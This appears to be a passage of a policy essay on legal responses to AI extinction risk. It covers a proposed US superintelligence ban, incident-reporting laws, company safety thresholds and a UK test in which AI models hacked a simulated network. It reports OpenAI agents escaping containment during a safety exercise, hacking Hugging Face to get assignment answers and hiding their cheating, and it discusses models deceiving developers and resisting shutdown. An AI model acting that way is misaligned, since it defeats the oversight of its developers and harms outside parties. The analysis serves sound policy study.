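For asteroids, Rhodes and Kemp found good arrangements for detection, tracking, warning and deflection research, mostly run by space agencies and scientists. Preparedness for an impact was limited and depended on general disaster agencies. Those involved hoped for enough warning to build resilience, which is reasonable for an asteroid discovered decades ahead but not for one discovered late. Food reserves would also help after other catastrophes that block sunlight, but bodies that each deal with one hazard have little reason to pay for them.

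### Why legal duties cluster in prevention

Law is better at preventing catastrophes than at helping survivors, partly because a legal duty has to fall on someone. If a laboratory is dangerous, the duty most obviously falls on the state where it operates. After a catastrophe, survivors might need food from countries that had done nothing wrong, and it is much less clear what those countries would owe them.

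Extinction would also leave no courts. Arvidsson's proposal focuses on accidental human extinction and prioritizes prevention over reaction and resistance. This is clearly right for the collider, because nobody could respond to a black hole that had swallowed the Earth. The reason is weaker for a pandemic or a hostile AI that people might still contain.

The reason is also political. *International Law for a Fragile World*, by Sayapin, argues that climate law suffers from a "preventive illusion", the belief that better pledges and compliance will be enough to avert collapse. Putting adaptation and resilience at the centre of the law would require governments to admit that prevention had partly failed and to decide who should bear the losses. Instead, they mostly treat adaptation as a matter of projects and funding.

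Existing law contains duties to warn. The ICJ has treated risk assessment, notification and consultation as part of the care that states must take. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania because it had not properly assessed industrial risks or informed the public. By analogy, if a government learned that a dangerous AI model had escaped, it might have to tell other governments, even if this embarrassed one of its own companies.

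The right to life can also require preparedness. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for a death in a mudslide because the authorities had neglected the town's defences and failed to warn residents. The breach lay in poor preparation, since Russia could not have stopped the rain. A court could similarly find a government in breach for having no plan for an AI emergency, though it would be harder to show what the plan should have included than to show what repairs a dam needed.

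Duties to assist are less developed. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) lists information sharing, joint efforts and technology transfer as parts of the duty to cooperate on climate change. These are far less demanding than a duty to feed another country after a global catastrophe. Sayapin wants early-warning systems, shared insurance and adaptation finance to become obligations instead of acts of charity, but these are mostly proposals.

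States can owe compensation for harm they wrongfully cause, and the ICJ's opinion allows for such claims over climate harm. But the court did not accept "polluter pays" as part of the applicable law, so a state that had taken due care might owe nothing. Sayapin adds that money cannot replace a drowned island or a lost culture. After extinction, there would be nobody to pay or receive compensation. Liability for smaller AI disasters could still give governments and developers a reason to be careful, but it would protect against extinction only by helping to prevent it.

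## Prevention by statute and the proposed US ban on superintelligence

A general duty to prevent harm leaves each government to decide what to forbid, while a statute can specify the forbidden acts, the agency that enforces the ban and the penalties. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would do all three for AI in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent US politician to seek an outright ban. The bill falls under restricting technology, one of Bostrom's four responses.

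### The case for acting before superintelligence exists

People who want a ban usually start from the claim that a hostile superintelligence would leave nobody able to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that nobody can reliably choose a modern AI system's goals, because developers train these systems instead of designing them. If a system's goals conflicted with human survival and it was far more capable than people, it could defeat any attempt to stop it. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone.

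Some employees of AI companies support the bill for similar reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Someone can therefore favour a ban without thinking disaster is likely.

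The argument for prevention is stronger because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can no longer control it. If each of the next ten generations of AI were equally likely to be the first uncontrollable one, a halt after three generations would have a 30% chance of coming too late. This uncertainty is a reason to ban steps towards superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. Vermeer's team at RAND raised the possibility that the AI would still need people to keep it running, which would weaken the argument.

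### What the bill would forbid

The bill contains three separate prohibitions, which would require quite different kinds of evidence.

| Prohibition | What it covers | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | How the system compares with people, or what it could do to them |
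| Ban on precursors | Systems with any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Whether the system displays such a trait |
| Pause on advanced AI | Systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations | How much computing the developer used |

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that came out before the bill text, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself requires a system to beat human performance in most of them. An AI about as good as a typical lawyer, doctor and programmer might meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

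The alternative definition, based on the power to destroy or disempower humanity, is hard to apply because no inspector can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The department would have to infer this from smaller tests, such as whether the system can break into a protected network or keep a plan secret.

The bill lists six precursor traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and gives circumventing restrictions to hack into computers as another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify a system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying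 a system with any one of the six traits, even for use inside the company that built it.

The pause is much easier to apply, because a developer can count operations. An advanced AI chip common in 2024 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many. The US bill would stop work at this threshold, while the European Union's AI Act uses it to presume that a model poses systemic risk and to place extra duties on the developer.

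The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A later Congress could therefore prolong it indefinitely, without voting for a ban, by refusing to fund the department.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

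Sanders and Casar also want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This could work for a system that a company had built but never run. If the system were already running and could disempower humanity, destroying it would be a response to a catastrophe, with all the difficulties the bill is meant to avoid.

Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

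The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on much weaker rules. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. In November 2026 he wrote "Ban RSI" on social media, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Reason reports that he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had already planned a temporary ban as part of a wider bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban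 Recursive AI* (2026).

Banning this one process could prevent a great deal, because the process might leave very little time for any other response. If developing the next generation of AI took 12 months, and each generation halved the time needed for the one after it, the following generations would take six months, three months and so on. Any number of generations would fit into two years, and a regulator who needed a year to write rules could miss most of them.

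Bottlenecks could prevent this. If four of those 12 months were spent building hardware and waiting for experiments, and AI could not shorten that part, each generation would take at least four months. Progress would still be fast, but a regulator would have a better chance of keeping up.

There is already some evidence of acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. A ban would therefore affect work that companies are doing now, although one doubling does not show that the acceleration will be self-reinforcing.

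The ban's scope is hard to define. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The term could cover anything from an engineer asking an AI to find an error in training code to a system choosing the experiments, running them and training its successor with no human involved. A law could set the limit by requiring people to approve each new training run, but if the AI had done all the work, they might approve it without really understanding it.

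### Whether the bill would outlaw existing AI

Reason mainly objects that the bill would criminalise today's AI for what a later system might do. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they said that existing models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are precursor traits, so by the sponsors' own description the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already run.

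The objection is correct about the wording, which has other odd results. It would also cover a poker program that bluffs, because bluffing deceives humans. Because the bill also bans possession, someone who had downloaded a capable model onto a private computer might be breaking the law. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That is true of the pause, which depends on training computation, but the objection concerns the ban on precursors.

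Supporters could reply that the law has to apply to existing systems if developers will use them to build superintelligence. This is a reasonable defence of the first trait but a poor defence of the phrase "could lead to", which might cover almost any advance in AI. Prosecutors and companies would disagree about what the phrase covers.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a legal analysis on the forum LessWrong, helps explain why the drafters targeted precursors. It argues against proposals to ban whatever could lead to human extinction, on the grounds that regulation has to take effect before the harm occurs and that companies would find ways around vague definitions. It recommends clear thresholds and points out that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors.

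The bill follows only part of this advice. The 10²⁵ threshold is clear, but it measures the size of a training run, which is a weak indicator of how dangerous the resulting system is. The precursor traits relate more directly to the danger but are much less precise. To make them usable, the department would have to specify tests, such as measuring how much faster a team of researchers works with the system than without it.

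The same analysis calls for strict liability, under which a developer is liable without proof of intent or carelessness. Reason already finds the bill too harsh because its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a company that avoided testing its models could claim ignorance. But strict criminal liability could unfairly imprison an engineer for a model trait that no reasonable test would have found. A better law might impose fines under strict liability but require proof of recklessness for prison.

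### Rivals and treaties

Other countries might continue developing superintelligence despite a US ban. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry can rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address foreign competition.

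A ban in one country could still reduce the danger. If an American and a Chinese project each had an independent 10% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one did so would be 19%. Stopping the American project would cut this to 10%. The ban would increase the overall risk only if it pushed the risk from the Chinese project above 19%, for instance by moving talented researchers to a less careful company. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a rival could control superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. People who think such control is feasible will worry about this far more than those who agree with Yudkowsky.

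The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposes the bill partly because it is unilateral. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. To make the ban less unilateral, the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls.

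The most detailed proposal for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Neither government would trust the other's word, so inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

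Chips are sensible to inspect because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. At the rate given above, eight such chips would need about a century to perform 10²⁵ operations.

Research is much harder to inspect because a new training method can begin with a few people and a small experiment. If that method cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, every limit on training runs would be ten times too generous. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be enough if governments adopted it today, but they accept that better methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

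An agreement also needs a way to deal with countries that refuse to join. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike between nuclear powers would be a clear case of response risk, because it could start the kind of war that other extinction planning is meant to prevent. Export controls are safer, but they don't affect chips that a country already has or can make itself.

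Some American politicians and campaigners want to start with less than a ban. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. His safety group praised Sanders and Casar but declined to endorse their ban. Inspectors under a modest agreement could at least find out whether a stricter one would be enforceable.

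Analysts at Chatham House have suggested that governments may not cooperate on AI until after a crisis. Supporters of a ban can hardly rely on this, since the crisis might kill everyone. A smaller disaster might be enough, but a recent incident has so far helped to produce only a proposed bill, and no law or treaty. Over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and that Sanders cited the attack when he announced the bill.

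### The cost of going without

Daniel Castro, who earlier warned about precautionary rules more generally, also opposes this bill. In a statement from the think tank he heads, ITIF (2026), he said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance science and lower costs for families. Scher and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their agreement would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe uses of AI. Sanders and Casar cannot answer it as easily, because their ban on precursors seems to cover many current systems.

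The size of the loss depends heavily on how long a ban lasts. If more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a ten-year pause would lose 10 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so the pause would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than an eighth of a point. The loss from a permanent ban would pass 80 million lives after 80 years and keep growing. These figures are invented, and they ignore future generations, who would benefit both from avoiding extinction and from better medicine.

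This supports Marcus's preference for a temporary measure over a permanent one, although the difference is smaller than it looks. Any later Congress could repeal a "permanent" statute if researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely. A treaty would be harder to undo, and a new department whose main job was to enforce the ban might be slow to recommend ending it.

### Milder forms of prevention

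Legislators have several options short of a ban, the weakest of which is to offer advice. Common Dreams contrasts the Sanders-Casar bill with the Stop Rogue AI Act, which offers voluntary federal guidelines. These might help a company that wants to be careful but does not know how, though they would do little to stop companies from cutting corners to keep up with their rivals.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to test their products and delay risky ones. Senator Dick Durbin's bill S. 2937, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would make both developers and deployers of AI liable for certain harms. But liability is far too weak an incentive to prevent catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A 1% chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage has an expected cost to society of 100 billion dollars. A company worth 50 billion dollars would go bankrupt long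 before it paid in full, so its owners' expected loss from the same risk is only 500 million dollars. They would pay no damages for human extinction, because no one would be left to sue them.

Compulsory insurance would improve on this a little. An insurer charges before anything goes wrong and can demand inspections or refuse cover, which would stop some projects from starting. But insurers have limited funds as well, and they can learn almost nothing about extinction from past claims. They would probably cap their cover without accounting for the worst outcomes.

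Certification gives a government the power to refuse approval. Under Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers that deployed an advanced system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. That is at least $365 million a year, which would ruin a small company, though a very large one might decide to pay it.

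Certification before release also comes late in the process. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which took place during a safety exercise. The Sanders-Casar requirement to submit plans before development is better suited to preventing loss of control, provided the department has staff who can understand the plans.

Limits on computing power act earlier still, because a developer that lacks the hardware cannot train the largest models. In March 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Such a moratorium would be simple to enforce because building sites are easy to find. However, it would leave existing data centres running and block new ones meant for hospitals or weather forecasting. A cap on the computing power used in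 individual training runs would be better targeted, but inspectors would need to see what happens inside each data centre.

Governments can also combine these measures. A model bill from 2024, which the blogger thezvi described in *RTFB*, would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with powers over permits and hardware monitoring. It also included civil and criminal liability and emergency powers. Under this permit system, officials would decide which systems are too dangerous, so Congress would not have to decide in advance. Officials could use better evidence, but they would also face constant pressure from the companies they regulate.

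### Prevention through the courts

Campaigners have also sought a halt without waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

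An injunction suits extinction risk because, unlike damages, it can take effect before any harm occurs. California's unfair competition law is a less suitable legal basis, since it generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, and a risk of extinction is not such a loss. The plaintiffs could point to smaller losses, but a judge might then order the companies only to stop the practice that caused those losses and let them continue building more capable models.

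Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case, and the judge would have no inspectors to check that they had stopped. Using the leaders' warnings as evidence against their companies could also lead lawyers to advise executives to keep quiet about extinction risk. Governments would then lose one of their few sources of early information about what developers fear.

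## Monitoring through incident reports and capability thresholds

Governments can require AI developers to test their models and report what goes wrong, instead of relying on what executives choose to say about extinction risk. This monitoring mostly targets models and the companies that build them, unlike Bostrom's preventive policing, which would monitor everyone.

Monitoring does not reduce any risk by itself. Finding an asteroid does not change its course, and discovering that an AI model can break into power stations does not make it less able to do so.

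### From measurement to action

Monitoring helps only if someone measures the danger, reports it, decides what to do and then does it. If each step had a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would work 66% of the time. If nobody had a duty to act on reports, and the chance of a decision therefore fell to 10%, the chain would work about 7% of the time, and a perfect test would raise this only to 8%. Better tests therefore help little when a government has not settled who must act on the results.

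Delays in reporting also matter. If an escaped model copied itself onto other machines and the number of copies doubled every day, officials who heard about it after 24 hours would face two copies, while those who heard after 15 days would face almost 33,000. California's law on frontier AI contains both time limits.

### Two laws on incident reporting

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires AI developers to publish safety information and report incidents. The EU AI Act states its reporting duty in general terms, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives details for companies that sign it.

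| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
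| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What the authority may do | Review reports, pass them on and summarise them every year | Request information, obtain access to a model or recall it |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, which is 200,000 times as high. A low threshold suits monitoring because small disasters happen more often and can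 warn of larger ones.

The list of incidents that developers must report is much narrower. Three of its four entries apply only after harm: someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and this leads to death or injury, a developer loses control of a model that then causes death or injury, or a catastrophic risk materialises. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

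A developer would therefore not have to report a model's escape if the model neither deceived the developer nor hurt anyone. Lawyers could also dispute whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in that attack, but it happened during a safety exercise. This gap is serious for extinction risk because near misses are the only events anyone could learn from.

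"Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have a separate duty that is better suited to loss of control. About every three months, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. These summaries could reveal a danger before it hurts anyone and before the model goes on sale.

The office must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt training or withdraw a model. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue even for the smallest company in that class. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under it. If a report showed that a model was about to cause a disaster, officials would need authority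 under another law to stop it.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and federal politicians tried to override state AI laws both before and after the governor signed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could displace it. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of SB 53's if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

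*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes systemic risks under the EU AI Act as risks that are specific to highly capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or society as a whole. The definition does not include a casualty figure.

The Act's list of serious incidents is broader than California's. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI system permanently disabled a power grid without injuring anyone, its developer would have to report this in Europe, but in California probably only if the damage exceeded a billion dollars or the system had deceived the developer.

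The code sets deadlines by severity. According to the law firm BCLP, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though BCLP attributes these limits to the Act, not the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also search news, research and incident databases for problems, and give users a clear way to report them. These steps are useful because a developer may never see what happens after a customer builds its model into another product.

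Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Article 55, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, lets providers use the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, but they may also demonstrate it in other ways. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the duties. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. On paper, then, the EU has every step in place, from a measurement to an order that a company must obey. However, a recall would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

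### If-then commitments

Even an authority with strong powers has to decide which results should make it use them. AI companies have tried to settle this question for themselves through if-then commitments, promises to apply a stated safeguard once a model reaches a stated capability threshold. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help design a biological weapon until it can reliably block such requests. The company makes this decision before it has a finished model and customers waiting for it.

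*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds triggers of this kind in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies also specify who decides and which documents the decision requires.

OpenAI's policy counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold, and it strengthened the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

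The policy worked in that OpenAI measured a danger and added protection, but 8.5% of the requests still got through. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring of high-risk users, which could catch people who keep trying.

Companies' promises to stop have been less durable than their promises to add safeguards. Mengesha's March 2026 paper describes company policies as firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if required safeguards are missing. But in February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a public statement against Anthropic cited this decision as a reason for calling the company unsafe.

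This weakness was predictable. A safeguard costs some money and annoys some customers, but a company that pauses can lose its place in the market, and the pause may reduce the total risk only slightly if rivals carry on. The company therefore has the most reason to abandon its promise just as its models approach the threshold. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic's proposals let a company lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. A conditional promise like this is easier to keep, but if every company made one, a single careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

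SB 53 makes developers' safety promises partly enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if they break it. However, each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that wanted to cross its own threshold could therefore change the framework first.

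### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Some governments have set up institutes to measure what AI models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced one of the clearest results so far. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research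 division's Windows machines. AISI gave the models only this goal and had planted no weaknesses in the network.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
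| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier networks. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). No security staff were watching for intruders, a standard Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network. In a real company, defenders might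 well notice an attack that lasts 15 hours. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the models' performance.

Vermeer's team at RAND thought a hostile AI would need four things, one of which was control of physical systems. The test is relevant to extinction risk mainly because breaking into networks is one way to get that control. But Zero Energy was a research company's network, not the controls of a power station or a weapon, and the models were pursuing a goal that AISI had given them.

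The finding seems to have changed the advice to defenders more than anything about the models. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, before its release, and OpenAI launched the model with a Critical rating about two weeks before AISI published. AISI's results support that rating. The NCSC responded on the day of publication with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to patch the rest within hours. The agency expects openly downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027.

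In Liu and colleagues' terms, this advice reduces exposure and vulnerability but not the hazard itself. It is sensible, and following it would also make a company harder for human criminals to attack. But it is only advice, and AISI has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model, however alarming the test results.

### The coordination gap in company policies

A dangerous finding may also require many organisations to act at once. Mengesha argues that company policies are poor preparation for this because they mostly cover what one developer should do before releasing a model. They contain no clear plan for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in biology laboratories. In such a crisis, companies and governments might be discussing crucial decisions with each other for the first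 time.

Mengesha starts from the premise that even prevention that is 99% reliable will sometimes fail. If developers faced 50 dangerous situations, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves the most investment against existential risk, but suspects that additional effort would now achieve more in coordination.

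Other fields already have standard ways to report or classify incidents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, which helps prevent disputes over terms in an emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify because a single incident can involve computer security, biology and crime.

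Coordination is also a public good. Everyone benefits from it, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate cooperation, in which players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they preferred to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position, since they disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous and do not know how their rivals would react.

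As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry would go further than a national risk register because each organisation would set out its own plans for failures that have not happened yet.

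Such a registry could give early warning of conflicts between plans that each look sound on their own. For example, a cloud provider might plan to shut down a developer's servers at the first sign that a model has escaped, while the developer plans to use the same servers to trace it.

Mengesha suggests that transparency may substantially improve coordination even without legal commitments. That is plausible where organisations do not know each other's plans, but less so where keeping a promise would be very expensive. Anthropic's commitments, for example, were already public when it reversed them. The paper also proposes bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its declared trigger occurred, which would address this problem more directly. Someone would still have to establish that the trigger had occurred, which could be difficult if the company controlled all the evidence.

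### Whether outsiders can check the thresholds

Critics of company policies object that thresholds differ between developers and that nobody outside can check them. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses High and Critical ratings, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, so a regulator cannot directly compare one company's label with another's. SB 53 does not solve this, because it lets each large developer define its own thresholds. Some variety is useful while nobody knows where the thresholds should be. But a company that sets its threshold too high can still comply fully with its own policy, and will probably release its models sooner than a careful company.

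The objection about checking is only partly right. AISI's test was one outside check on OpenAI, and the security company Irregular carried out another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Both sets of results fit OpenAI's account of a large increase in ability. However, Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, and UK law does not require developers to give AISI early access to their models.

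It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A tester who watches a model break into a network knows that it can. If the model fails, the tester may have used poor tools or stopped too early. Hacking is one of the easier abilities to check, because the model either recovers a password or does not. It is much harder to test safely whether a model would evade human control in the real world, although this matters more for extinction risk.

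Employees can provide some of the missing information. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but the new protection covers only those responsible for assessing or managing safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits every year from 2030. The final law only requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and a developer may be able to comply by reporting that none were.

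Giving every company's models the same test would answer much of the criticism. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models, and if it used the Zero Energy network for all of them, officials could compare the results whatever thresholds the companies had chosen. In the EU, the Commission could prevent companies from opting out by using its power to demand access. Keeping the test hard enough would be difficult. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. Once every leading model can solve it, officials can no longer use it to tell a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one, so AISI would need to have harder networks ready before then.

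## Preparedness in national risk assessment and AI crisis planning

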